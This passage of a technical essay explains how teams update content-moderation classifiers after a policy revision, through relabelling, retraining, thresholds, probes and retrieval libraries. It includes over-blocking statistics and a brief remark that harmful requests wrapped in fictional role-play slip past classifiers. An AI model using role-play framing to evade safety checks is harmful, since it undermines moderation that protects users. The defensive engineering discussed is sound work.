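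Another way is to label only the most informative items, which machine-learning researchers call active learning. MIT's course notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* describe an idealised case in which the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n random labels, but to 1/2ⁿ with n well-chosen ones. Getting the error down to 1% would then take about 100 random labels or seven well-chosen ones. Real classifiers don't come close to this, partly because retraining a large model after every label is too expensive, so teams choose labels in batches.

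Markov and colleagues chose messages to label from OpenAI's traffic. They took some at random, some that their current model scored above a threshold, and some that it scored near 0.5, where it was least certain. To test this approach, known as active learning, they started with 6,000 labelled public examples and added about 2,000 messages in each of three rounds, each time choosing from 500,000. About 40% of these messages broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of a random selection. Depending on the category, active learning found 10 to 22 times as many violations as random selection, and the resulting model was better in every category.

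This method needs care after a revision because the scores come from the old classifier. Messages that score near 0.5 are close to the old boundary, and the new one may be elsewhere. If the revision narrows the policy, high-scoring messages are a better source of flipped items. About 27% of the messages the chat service blocks are fiction or news that the new policy permits, so reviewers would find 500 flipped items by reading about 1,850 blocked messages, compared with about 167,000 randomly sampled ones. If the revision widens the policy, high scores don't help much, and the service would do better to choose messages using a model with the new policy in its prompt.

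Google Research (2025) announced a method like this in August 2025 and used it to classify unsafe ads. The blogger joejoe1313 (2025) summarised the steps in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. A language model first labels a large pool of items, using a prompt with few or no examples. Software then clusters the items and finds where those labelled as violating overlap with those labelled as permitted. Experts label these confusing cases, the team trains the model on their answers, and the process repeats until the model's agreement with the experts stops improving.

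About 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds, replaced roughly 100,000 labels from crowd workers. Agreement between the model and the experts rose by 55% to 65%. One reviewer producing 300 labels a week would take a week and a half to produce 450.

This is an impressive saving, but other revisions may not match it. Google changed both who labelled the items and which items they labelled, so some of the gain probably came from using experts. The gain was also reported for a model with 3.25 billion parameters, and a much smaller classifier may need more examples. The percentage is relative, so if agreement had started at a kappa of 0.30, a 60% rise would take it to 0.48, which still leaves plenty of disagreement.

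Liu and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler way of choosing training examples. They ran a language model six times on each of 677 examples and picked the 61 on which its answers varied. Training on those 61 gave an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677. Training only on examples the model always got right gave 0.79.

They also found that they could leave out the examples the model always got wrong without losing much, perhaps because some of those had bad labels. After a policy change, this filter would remove the examples the model most needs, because a model that still follows the old policy will get every item whose label flipped wrong each time.

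None of these methods fixes the old training set. If the chat service adds 450 well-chosen labels to its existing 40,000, the 1,000 stale labels remain and outnumber the new ones. The service has to correct the old violence labels or train without them.

### Finding the stale labels with a model

Markov and colleagues looked for mislabelled items by training a model on each half of their data and using it to check the other half. If an audit found that more than 30% of what the model flagged was mislabelled, they relabelled all the flagged items. This method misses outdated labels because both halves follow the old policy. The fix is to train the checking model on labels that follow the new policy.

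Suppose the chat service has reviewers relabel a random 1,000 of its 4,000 violence messages, which corrects about 250 stale labels. It trains a model on the relabelled messages and runs it on the other 3,000, which contain 750 stale labels. If the model flags 600 of the stale labels and 225 correct ones, 73% of the flagged labels are wrong. This is far above the 30% cut-off that Markov and colleagues used, so reviewers relabel all 825. They have then read 1,825 messages instead of 4,000, and 150 stale labels remain.

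The 30% cut-off is a judgement about reviewers' time, since at that rate they read just over three items for each mistake they fix. After a revision, the service should apply the cut-off to each kind of message separately. If role-play accounts for a tenth of the flagged messages and all its labels are outdated, the overall rate could still be below 30%, and nobody would relabel the role-play messages.

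A general language model can check labels without any training. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) built a safety classifier from public and private datasets whose labels often depended on keywords rather than context. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge every item again and explain its answer, and they audited samples of its proposed changes. This process changed 20.9% of the labels on 48,218 texts, moving 9,738 from "failed" to "passed" and only 341 the other way.

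For images, the team was more cautious and kept every "failed" label, even where Gemini disagreed. This makes sense if missing a violation is the main worry, but after a revision that narrows the policy, the same rule would keep every stale label. The chat service should instead let the model propose changes only from "violating" to "permitted".

The high rate of changes doesn't show how many were improvements, because Avinash and colleagues don't give an error rate for Gemini's labels. The 48,218 texts include the test items, so if Gemini consistently mislabelled some kind of text, the classifier would learn the mistake and the test would count it as correct. People should therefore label the gold set without seeing a language model's labels. The service should also keep the same model and prompt throughout the relabelling, since Dobi and colleagues warn that a language model's judgements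 can drift when its developer updates it.

The chat service can save most of its reviewers' time by having them check the messages on which a language model disagrees with the stored label, much as Chakrabarti and colleagues had reviewers check disagreements when comparing two wordings of a policy. Suppose the model applies the new policy to all 4,000 messages and marks 1,050 as permitted, made up of 900 of the 1,000 messages with stale labels and 150 real violations. Reviewers check these 1,050, plus a random 300 of the messages on which the model agreed with the stored label.

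| Method | Messages read | Reviewer-weeks | Stale labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel everything | 4,000 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Relabel 1,000, train a model, relabel what it flags | 1,825 | 6.1 | 150 |
| Check a language model's disagreements and a sample of the rest | 1,350 | 4.5 | About 90 |

These figures assume that reviewers make no mistakes, and the last two rows use invented error rates. The random sample of 300 should contain about ten stale labels. If most of them are on role-play examples, the service can search for more role-play next.

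### Starting again or continuing from the old model

Once the labels are corrected, the service can either continue training the current classifier or start again from a general pretrained model. Continuing is quicker and should keep more of what the classifier learned about other categories. But the current classifier's parameters encode the old rule, which the new training has to undo.

Liu and colleagues have some indirect evidence for starting again. They compared supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce labelled answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes out its reasoning and is rewarded for good answers. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training on thousands of examples raised recall at 90% precision by 5 to 15 percentage points, but the gain was much smaller after supervised training on tens of thousands. They concluded that heavy earlier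 training anchors a model to the patterns it has learned. They didn't test a policy change, though a classifier trained at length on an old policy could well be anchored in the same way.

For a small classifier with a full set of corrected labels, starting again is better than continuing from the old weights. Markov and colleagues trained theirs from a general GPT model in at most three passes through the data, and that much computing time is likely to cost less than months of expert labelling. Continuing makes more sense when the model is large or the revision is minor, but the training data should still include the unchanged categories, or the classifier may get worse at them.

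### Training on a few hundred examples

A service that can't wait for thousands of labels can adapt a large model with far fewer. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) used prompt-tuning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and learns a short series of numerical inputs to place before each message. For Google's PaLM model, which has 62 billion parameters, the series contained only 81,920 numbers. Each new policy gets its own series, so nothing carries over from training on the old one.

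On a set of offensive sentences that people had written to fool a classifier, PaLM reached an F1 score of 0.77 after training on 80 examples, while an older model, BERT, had scored 0.67 after training on 24,000. Model size made a large difference. T5 XXL, which is smaller than PaLM at 11 billion parameters, scored 0.18 with 80 examples and needed 2,000 to match PaLM's best score of 0.91. The researchers also noticed that retraining all of a large model's parameters on a small dataset can lead to overfitting, where the model fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

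With 2,000 examples, PaLM scored lower on multi-turn dialogue (0.68 to 0.81 on three datasets) than on single sentences (0.91 and 0.95 on two datasets). The chat service should expect results closer to the lower figures if it judges messages in context. Current models would probably do better than PaLM, but running a large model on a million messages a day is expensive. The service could instead use a large model to propose labels for training a smaller classifier.

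Reinforcement learning can also work with little data. In Liu and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat supervised training on tens of thousands. However, their models had the policy in the prompt, and a fixed-policy classifier would probably need more examples to learn the same rules.

When the reward depended mainly on the final answer, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and stopped giving real reasons. The team improved results by also rewarding reasoning that met a written rubric, which raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61 on one task. A rubric contains policy rules too, so a company that changes its policy has to revise the rubric before retraining. Otherwise, the model may be rewarded for reasoning that leads to the old answer.

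### Damage to other categories

Retraining for one category can make a classifier worse at another. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 artificial examples to reduce false alarms about sentences that only mention a demographic group. The examples paired insults about people with the same insults about objects, so that the model would learn to use both the insult and its target. The model's area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.417 to 0.551 for hate but fell from 0.165 to 0.093 for extremely graphic violence.

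The chat service could use similar pairs, such as the same stabbing in a short story and in a threat to a neighbour. It would also need real threats written as stories, or the classifier might learn to accept anything that begins "Chapter One". The quality of the examples matters more than their number. When Markov and colleagues added a large amount of machine-generated text without checking its labels, their model got worse.

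The design of a classifier can limit this kind of damage. Markov and colleagues gave each category its own small output network, which reduced interference between categories compared with a shared output network, although the categories still shared the rest of the model. Avinash and colleagues separated the categories further. They left the base model unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each of their four categories. With this design, the chat service could retrain its violence adapter without changing its hate or harassment scores.

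If the categories share parameters, the service should run the old and new classifiers on the same stored messages and compare their decisions in every category. Some decisions will change because training involves chance. The service can estimate how many by training the new classifier twice with different random starting points and comparing the two versions. If the two versions disagree on 50 harassment decisions but the old and new classifiers disagree on 500, people should read a sample of the 500 before the service switches.

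### Testing that the old rule is gone

A service that keeps the old expert labels for its gold set, as Tian and colleagues do at Pinterest, can also check whether the retrained classifier's verdict on each flipped item matches the old label. These items must not have been in the training set, because the classifier might otherwise have memorised them.

Suppose the old classifier blocked 180 of 200 newly permitted messages and the new one blocks 20. Whether 10% is low enough depends on how often the new classifier blocks similar messages that were always permitted, such as mildly violent stories. If it also blocks about 10% of those, the remaining mistakes are probably ordinary ones, but if it blocks only 2%, it is still partly applying the old rule.

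A classifier could pass this test by ignoring violence altogether, so the service must also check that it still catches about 90% of real violations. A stricter test uses pairs of messages that get the same label under the old rule but different labels under the new one, such as a stabbing in a story and a threat to stab a neighbour. The service can count how many pairs have both messages labelled correctly by the classifier.

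When a classifier still blocks a story, a technique from Markov and colleagues can help explain why. They removed words from a message one at a time, as long as the model's score stayed above 0.8, to see which words the score depended on. On average, this cut messages from 722 characters to 16. If a blocked battle scene shrinks to "blood everywhere", the classifier is probably still flagging gore regardless of context. The service should then look for stale labels on similar scenes and add more permitted examples of them before retraining.

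## Repairing a classifier without retraining it

While the chat service relabels its training data, the old classifier keeps blocking about 2,700 permitted messages a day. Engineers can change many of those decisions without retraining the model. Adjusting the threshold is quickest, but it only makes the classifier stricter or more lenient. Making an exception for fiction and news takes more work, because the system needs a signal that distinguishes a story from a threat.

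### What a threshold can change

Raising a threshold reduces over-blocking but lets more violations through, a trade-off that *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets operators adjust continuously.

Moving the threshold is useful when a revision changes how severe content must be before the service blocks it. It is less useful for the chat service's exemption. The service's old annotators gave graphic stories and real threats the same label, so the labels did not train the classifier to score them differently. If their scores have the same distribution, fiction and news make up 30% of the graphic violence that the classifier blocks at any threshold.

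| Threshold | Real violations blocked | Fiction and news blocked | Other permitted messages blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 6,300 | 2,700 | 1,000 | 63% | 90% |
| Higher | 4,200 | 1,800 | 300 | 67% | 60% |
| Much higher | 2,100 | 900 | 50 | 69% | 30% |

Precision can never rise above 70%, and the service would have to let most real violations through to get close.

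Real classifiers may score stories somewhat lower than threats, but the scores probably overlap a lot. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) found that language models often fail to distinguish using harmful language from mentioning it, and that even GPT-4 was very sensitive to surface wording. *GLiGuard* (2026) analyzes a newer classifier's errors and reports that the genuine false alarms came mainly from trigger words in harmless contexts.

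A classifier trained to grade severity might separate some of these messages. The scale in *BingoGuard* (2025) ranks accounts of violence, fictional or real, below threats, provided they aren't extremely graphic and don't glorify violence. A threshold between those two levels would release milder stories. But the scale puts descriptions of extreme violence at the top, so the threshold wouldn't release the goriest battle scenes.

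Choosing a new threshold can work poorly even when only the policy's strictness changes. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,000 test items into five levels of severity, drew the line between safe and unsafe in three different places, and chose a new threshold for each classifier each time. On users' prompts, Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 83.0% under the strictest definition and 67.1% under the loosest. Part of that drop comes from F1 itself, because half of the items were violations under the strictest definition but only a quarter under the loosest. Still, Llama Guard 3 scored only 66.7% under the strictest definition, exactly what it would have scored by flagging everything. Ding and colleagues' own model, trained to give a severity score from 0 to 100, stayed between 78.3% and 84.0%.

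Some classifiers give very few scores between zero and one, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall. A team should therefore plot the scores on its own traffic before planning to repair a classifier by moving its threshold.

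### Adding a second check

The chat service could leave the threshold alone and run a second check on messages the classifier blocks for violence. If the check identifies a message as fiction or news, and the classifier hasn't flagged it under any other category, the service lets it through. Since the revised policy only allows more content, the check has to process only 10,000 messages a day, or 1% of the traffic, which makes it practical to use a large language model.

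If the check recognised 90% of the blocked fiction and news but mistook 5% of the real violations for exempt messages, it would release 2,430 permitted messages and 315 violations a day. Precision would rise from 63% to 82%, and recall would fall from 90% to 85.5%. No threshold in the table comes close to that combination of precision and recall.

However, the exemption has to be recognisable. A "story" tag would be easy to check, but anyone could put it on a threat. Harmful requests inside elaborate fictional role-play were the main weakness among the genuine violations missed in *GLiGuard*. Checking only whether a message is fiction would let more of these through, so the check should also cover whether the message threatens a real person.

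The service should run this check on all messages blocked for violence, not just the uncertain ones. After a policy revision, the old classifier will wrongly block many battle scenes with high confidence, and a check limited to uncertain cases would miss them. Such a limited check is still a good way to catch ordinary mistakes. Na found that a different classifier's error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when the less confident half of its cases got a second review.

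If the revision had forbidden more content, the check would have to cover the 990,000 messages that the classifier passes. The service could use keywords or a small model to choose which of them to check, but this could miss violations, just as OpenAI's two-stage system can.

### Correcting verdicts from the classifier's internal state

The old classifier may already compute the information that a second check needs. Many safety classifiers are general language models that developers trained further on safety labels. Such a model can still represent features of a text that don't affect its verdict, perhaps including whether the text is a story.

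Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use this information to correct a classifier without changing it:

1. The classifier judges a prompt and response "safe" or "unsafe". Software records this verdict, v, together with the classifier's internal state, z, a list of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers from its final layer.
2. The verdict determines which of two probes to use. A probe is a very small model that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in z. One probe handles "safe" verdicts and the other handles "unsafe" ones.
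3. A calibration step converts the sum into the probability that the verdict conflicts with the operator's policy.
4. If this probability is above one half, the software flips the verdict.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to:

P(verdict is wrong) = σ(a_v × (w_v · z) + b_v)

Here w_v contains the weights of the probe for verdict v, a_v and b_v are that probe's calibration values, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

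The repair uses separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something permitted. A single linear probe would have to use the same weights for both verdicts. Separate probes gave better agreement with the policy in all 60 of Sandoval and Topcu's paired comparisons.

At the chat service, the probe for "unsafe" verdicts could learn from relabelled examples that these verdicts are usually wrong when the text resembles a story. It could then release a battle scene and keep blocking a threat, even if the classifier scored both at 0.95.

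Sandoval and Topcu tested the method on three open classifiers, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Beaver. They used two public datasets of prompts and responses, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, labelled every item according to a written policy. The arrows show the change from the classifier alone to the classifier with probes.

| Classifier and dataset | Agreement with the policy labels | Missed unsafe items caught | Safe items blocked |
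|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

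Agreement improved in every row, but in three rows the probes also blocked more safe items. At the chat service, Beaver's increase of seven percentage points on PKU-SafeRLHF would mean almost 70,000 more wrongly blocked messages a day. The real number would probably be far lower, because most chat messages are easier to judge than these test items. Violations are also much rarer in live traffic than in such datasets, so the service would need to calibrate the probes on its own messages. If a policy revision only permits more content, the service could use just the probe for "unsafe" verdicts, because that probe can release messages but not block them.

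Sandoval and Topcu's probes caught 70% of the unsafe items that Llama Guard 3 missed on PKU-SafeRLHF when they could use the classifier's internal state, but 22% when given only its score.

The probes also learn the labelling model's mistakes. GPT-5-Nano agreed with the datasets' human labels on about 92% of items in PKU-SafeRLHF and 93% in WildGuardMix. Judged by those human labels instead, the corrections helped in four of the six combinations and hurt in the other two. WildGuard's agreement with the human labels on WildGuardMix, which includes data WildGuard was trained on, fell from 98.7% to 95.7%. The chat service should therefore have people check the labelling model's verdicts on fiction and news before training probes on them.

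### Adding a rule the classifier never learned

Sandoval and Topcu also ran a test closer to a policy revision. Their written policy included a clause that counts an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the answer contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not been trained on this clause. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their recall was about 12 points lower on violations of the clause than on violations they had learned to detect. With the probes, recall on the clause came within 1.8 points of recall on the familiar violations. On WildGuardMix, the probes also raised recall on the clause, but a larger gap remained.

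This is encouraging, but the probes may not have learned much about the clause itself. They caught about the same share of the items Beaver had missed under the new clause as under the old ones. The gain was larger for the new clause because Beaver had missed more of its violations. The test also added a prohibition, so it is only indirect evidence about exemptions like the chat service's. WildGuard's results on PKU-SafeRLHF are more relevant to exemptions, since the probes nearly halved its over-blocking.

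A service can use this method only if it can read the classifier's internal state, which usually means running the model itself. It also needs many labels. The probes in these tests used about 13,000 labelled items from one dataset and 9,400 from the other, including those used for calibration. A language model can supply the labels much faster than expert reviewers. If the service later changes the classifier's weights, it has to refit the probes, because the internal state will have changed.

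### Using the probes to detect drift

The probes' estimates can also show when traffic has changed. Sandoval and Topcu separately count the "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts that have less than a 50% or 95% estimated chance of being right. If a count stays above its usual level, the system raises an alarm.

A test of the alarm with Llama Guard 3 left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training. Each category was then mixed into recorded traffic, with its share rising gradually from zero to 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 of these runs, at a median share of 11.5%. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs with nothing added.

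In a separate experiment, each alarm led to a repair attempt. The system collected up to four batches of 300 new labels, refitted the probes after each batch and tested them on another 300 labelled items. It accepted the new probes if recall and over-blocking were no more than five percentage points worse than before the drift. The repair succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes, and the median episode used 600 labels. The other 21 would have gone on to fine-tuning.

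The repairs were often small. Recall improved in only 44 of the 79 successful episodes, and the median change was 1.4 points, so many of the old probes were probably close to passing already. Fine-tuning may not add much. Sandoval and Topcu tried it on one difficult episode, using 480 labels. With refitted probes, recall was 78.6% for the original classifier and 79.1% for the fine-tuned one. Over-blocking was about 3% for both.

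This monitor, like others that work without new labels, would not detect a policy revision. Probes trained on the old policy would keep estimating whether each verdict follows that policy, so the service has to refit them when the policy changes, without waiting for an alarm.

### Storing the policy as labelled examples

A service can also switch to a system that compares each message with a library of labelled examples. Building one takes more work than patching the old classifier, but when the policy changes again, the service can edit the examples instead of retraining a model.

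*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built at Meta. For each prompt, the system finds the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones in its library. A fine-tuned language model then takes the prompt and these four examples and estimates the probability that the prompt is unsafe. According to the paper, changes to the library take effect within minutes to hours, whereas retraining usually takes days to weeks.

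Adding examples to the library helped a lot on unfamiliar data. On one outside dataset, the system's area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.229 to 0.791 after the researchers added 1,691 examples from that dataset and one other.

Changing the labels of existing examples worked well only for turning safe verdicts into unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations stored with the examples. The system then classified as unsafe 99.5% of the safe prompts it had previously passed, but it classified as safe only 12.3% of the unsafe prompts. The researchers attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying Llama 3 model.

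Class-RAG therefore looks much better suited to new prohibitions than to new exemptions. If the 12.3% rate applied to the chat service, relabelling its stored examples would release only about 330 of the 2,700 wrongly blocked messages. The true number could well be higher, because accepting a battle scene as fiction conflicts less with a model's safety training than accepting every kind of harmful request. Li and colleagues used retrieved examples mainly to catch new violations in Google's ads, so their quick results don't show how well retrieval handles exemptions.

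A retrieval system can be too lenient as well as too strict. *RAG-Safe* (2026) found that conventional commercial and open-source retrieval systems consistently missed unsafe content in a small controlled test. A team that edits its library should check for both kinds of error.

### Letting the examples vote

CaseLaw, the system that Lu and colleagues tested at Xiaohongshu, has no classification model after the retrieval step, so no model can override the examples' labels. A model called NoteCap first turns each post into a structured summary containing key quotations, the main claim, the topic and the type of expression. Software finds the 16 stored cases with the most similar summaries. Each case has its own similarity threshold and votes for its current label only if the new post is similar enough:

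votes for label L = number of the 16 cases that have label L and meet their own threshold

The label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the one whose voting cases are more similar on average wins. If no case meets its threshold, the post goes to a human reviewer.

Suppose the chat service used this system and a new battle scene got votes from six stored stories and three threats. Under the old policy, all nine cases would be labeled "violating". Once reviewers relabel the stories, the vote becomes six to three for "permitted" without a change to any model.

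The test on 50,000 posts used four exemptions that changed 10,000 labels. Lu and colleagues compared CaseLaw with several other methods, including language models that received examples from a library nobody updated. The table gives precision averaged over the four risk levels.

| Method | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% |
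| Examples from a library that stayed the same | 64.9% | 54.1% |

CaseLaw's advantage over the fine-tuned model grew from 7.4 to 17.8 points. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the fine-tuned model was retrained on the revised labels, which neither the paper nor its appendices specify.

The results suggest that the fine-tuned model wasn't retrained. Its average recall was 76.6% under the old policy. If it kept giving the same answers after a fifth of the labels changed, it would still get about 76.6% of the unaffected posts right, which contributes 61.3 points to its new recall. On the affected posts, its previously correct answers would now be wrong, and at most the other 23.4% could become right, adding no more than 4.7 points. Its new recall should therefore be between 61% and 66%, and Lu and colleagues report 65.6%. This calculation is rough because the reported recall is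 an average over four risk levels and the affected posts may have been harder than the rest. A retrained model that performed poorly on the exemptions could also have produced this figure.

The test most likely shows that a library with new labels beats a model trained on old ones. It doesn't show that editing a library works better than retraining on the same new labels. CaseLaw also did better under the old policy, which is a fairer comparison of the two methods because both had current labels.

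Class-RAG's drop is also hard to interpret, since the paper doesn't specify whether the model's library received the new labels. If it did, the result would fit the earlier finding that Class-RAG tends not to apply exemptions.

### The library's labels need revising too

CaseLaw still requires relabelling, even though it avoids retraining. Its library contained the 40,000 training posts, so about 8,000 labels had to change if the changes were spread evenly. In the experiment, moderators had already recorded which posts qualified for an exemption. A company revising its policy in practice would first have to find and correct the outdated labels, which is usually the slow and expensive part.

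As with a training set, correcting only some of the labels can leave part of the old rule in place. If reviewers miss all the role-play cases, the system will mostly retrieve those cases, with their outdated labels, when it classifies new role-play messages, and it will keep blocking the new messages.

The mix of examples also matters. Lu and colleagues found that when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, recall for the worst-performing label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. The chat service has nine times as many messages without a violence label as with one, so it shouldn't load all 40,000 into a library. Lu and colleagues also found that the average F1 score fell from 83.8% to 69.5% when near-duplicates made up three quarters of the library. A better library for the chat service would have similar numbers of permitted and violating messages, with many kinds of fiction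 and news among the permitted ones.

The summaries also have to preserve whatever the new rule depends on. If a summary records a stabbing but not whether it happened in a story, fictional and real stabbings will retrieve the same cases, and relabelling won't separate them. The service would have to change the summaries and process the whole library again.

### Retrieving policy passages instead

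A library can also hold passages from the policy itself. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) built a hate speech classifier that finds the passages most relevant to a post and gives them to a language model along with the post. To test policy revisions, they used template sentences about Trump voters, homeless people and furries (a subculture whose members identify with animal characters).

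Adding these groups to the policy's list of protected identities was enough for the system to reach an F1 score of 97.2% on the new sentences, compared with 98.8% on the original test set. Willats and colleagues then removed one group at a time. The system correctly allowed 97% to 99% of the sentences about the removed group, including attacks that it had previously flagged. Class-RAG handled this kind of exemption badly when its labels were reversed. However, the sentences in this test were made from templates and are probably easier to judge than real posts.

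The edits also had side effects. When Willats and colleagues removed homeless people from the list, the system's detection of hate against Trump voters fell from 94% to 85%, even though the policy still protected Trump voters. The researchers suspect that overlapping definitions or terminology in the policy documents caused the drop. A team should retest the groups and categories it didn't mean to change, even after a one-line edit.

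## Classifiers that read the policy when they decide

If the chat service used a classifier that reads the policy, it could handle its revision by adding a clause to the prompt, so that graphic violence is a violation "unless the message is fiction or news". It would not have to find outdated labels or retrain a model, and in principle the classifier would apply the exemption to the next message.

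A classifier that reads the policy can follow a revision only if its verdict depends on the policy's text. Language models learn a general idea of harm in training, so a model might block a gory battle scene because it resembles harmful content, even if the policy in the prompt permits it. Most tests wouldn't reveal this, since most policies forbid much the same things. The model would fail mainly where a policy departs from the usual view of harm, and a revision can easily create such cases.

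### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

OpenAI calls its own policy-reading classifier Safety Reasoner. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, use the same approach. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement fine-tuning on policy labelling. The model worked out in writing how a policy applied to a piece of content and received a reward when its judgment matched that of human experts.

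OpenAI can now change a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier, and it plans releases around this. It often launches a new AI model with strict policies, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. This would be impractical if each adjustment required relabeling thousands of examples.

The main drawback of safety reasoning is the computing power it uses, which was up to 16% of the total in some recent launches. OpenAI reduces this by first using small classifiers to select which content Safety Reasoner checks, for instance in biology and self-harm. In some cases Safety Reasoner also runs in the background, so users don't have to wait, and the system can still intervene if it finds unsafe content.

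To measure accuracy, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it had the right label under every policy. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, and gpt-oss-120b, the general model that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b is based on, scored 32.5%. This scoring is harsh. If each item came with five policies, a model that got 86% of the individual labels right would get all five right less than half the time, assuming its mistakes were independent.

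On OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had an F1 score of 82.9% and gpt-oss-120b had 80.4%. The special training added only 2.5 points on this dataset, compared with 14 on the test with several policies. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but an improvement in following policies may barely change the score on a conventional test.

### Giving the same text opposite labels

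Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, a policy-reading model with 9 billion parameters, so that a fixed idea of harm would not help it. They call the method Contradictory Example Training. For each of seven kinds of harm, they wrote a moderate policy and four variants that ranged from very permissive to very strict. For some kinds of harm, they also made three to five smaller variants of each policy, for instance by removing one group from the list of those protected from hate speech. This produced roughly 15 to 25 policies on the same subject. They then used an AI tool to label the same texts under each policy, and checked the labels it was inconsistent about.

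The labels contradict each other unless the model takes the policy into account. If 10 of 20 policies forbid a certain insult, a model that gives the same verdict under every policy gets half of the labels wrong, however well it recognizes insults. The smaller variants change the wording only by deleting an item from a list, so the model also has to detect the omission.

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on texts and policy variants it had not seen in training. The table compares CoPE's F1 scores with those of GPT-4o, a much larger general model from OpenAI.

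| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside dataset | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

These are good results for a model that answers in under a fifth of a second. But apart from the outside dataset, where the two models tied, the tests used policies that the team had written and labelled in much the same way as the training data, which probably favoured CoPE. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

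A more important limit is that the method needs policies so clear that people who apply them independently agree with an F1 score of at least 0.9. With a vague policy, a model can get many labels right by guessing what most people would find offensive, without learning to read the policy's text. The chat service's exemption may not be clear enough to reach that level of agreement. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained and tested CoPE only in English.

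In *DynaGuard* (2025), Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues applied the same basic idea on a larger scale. They built a dataset with 40,000 policies, many on business matters such as discounts and returns, and found that learning about harm does little to teach a model to follow rules. Training a small model on ordinary safety examples raised its F1 score on a test with unfamiliar rules from 26.7% to 33.3%. Training the same model on the new dataset instead raised it to 75.4%. Llama Guard 3, which accepts custom categories, scored 13.1% on this test.

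*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a similar method for text and images. The researchers edited rules, for instance by adding exemptions, and relabelled the same content under the edited rules. When the rules changed at the time of use, their model's accuracy was 74%, compared with 65% for a general model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

### A score for changing the verdict

Song and colleagues designed PolicyShiftBench to test whether a model changes its verdict when the policy changes. It has 2,000 cases but only 265 images, so each image appears with between seven and eight sets of policies on average. Since the researchers compute the correct labels from recorded facts about the images, they know which changes of policy should reverse the verdict. They calculate what they call the Policy Shift Score as follows:

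1. Group the cases that share an image and a risk category, such as violence.
2. Within each group, list every pair of cases in which one policy blocks the image and the other permits it.
3. Count a pair as correct only if the model gets both verdicts right.
4. Work out the share of correct pairs in each group and average it over the groups.

A model can have a respectable F1 score without following the policy. Suppose half the cases are violations and a model blocks everything. It catches all the violations, and half of its decisions to block are correct, so its F1 score is 67%. Its Policy Shift Score is zero because it gets one verdict wrong in every pair. One of the tested models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, behaved almost like this on half the benchmark, with an F1 score of 65.9% and a Policy Shift Score of 2.0.

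| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 | 6.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.2 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised safety classifier, has a slightly higher F1 score than GPT-5.4. A team that looked only at F1 might choose it and then find that policy edits have almost no effect.

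Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both right in 25% of pairs. Llama Guard 4, GuardReasoner and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all score below that, probably because they usually give the same verdict under both policies, which can never count as correct, and not because they misunderstand the images.

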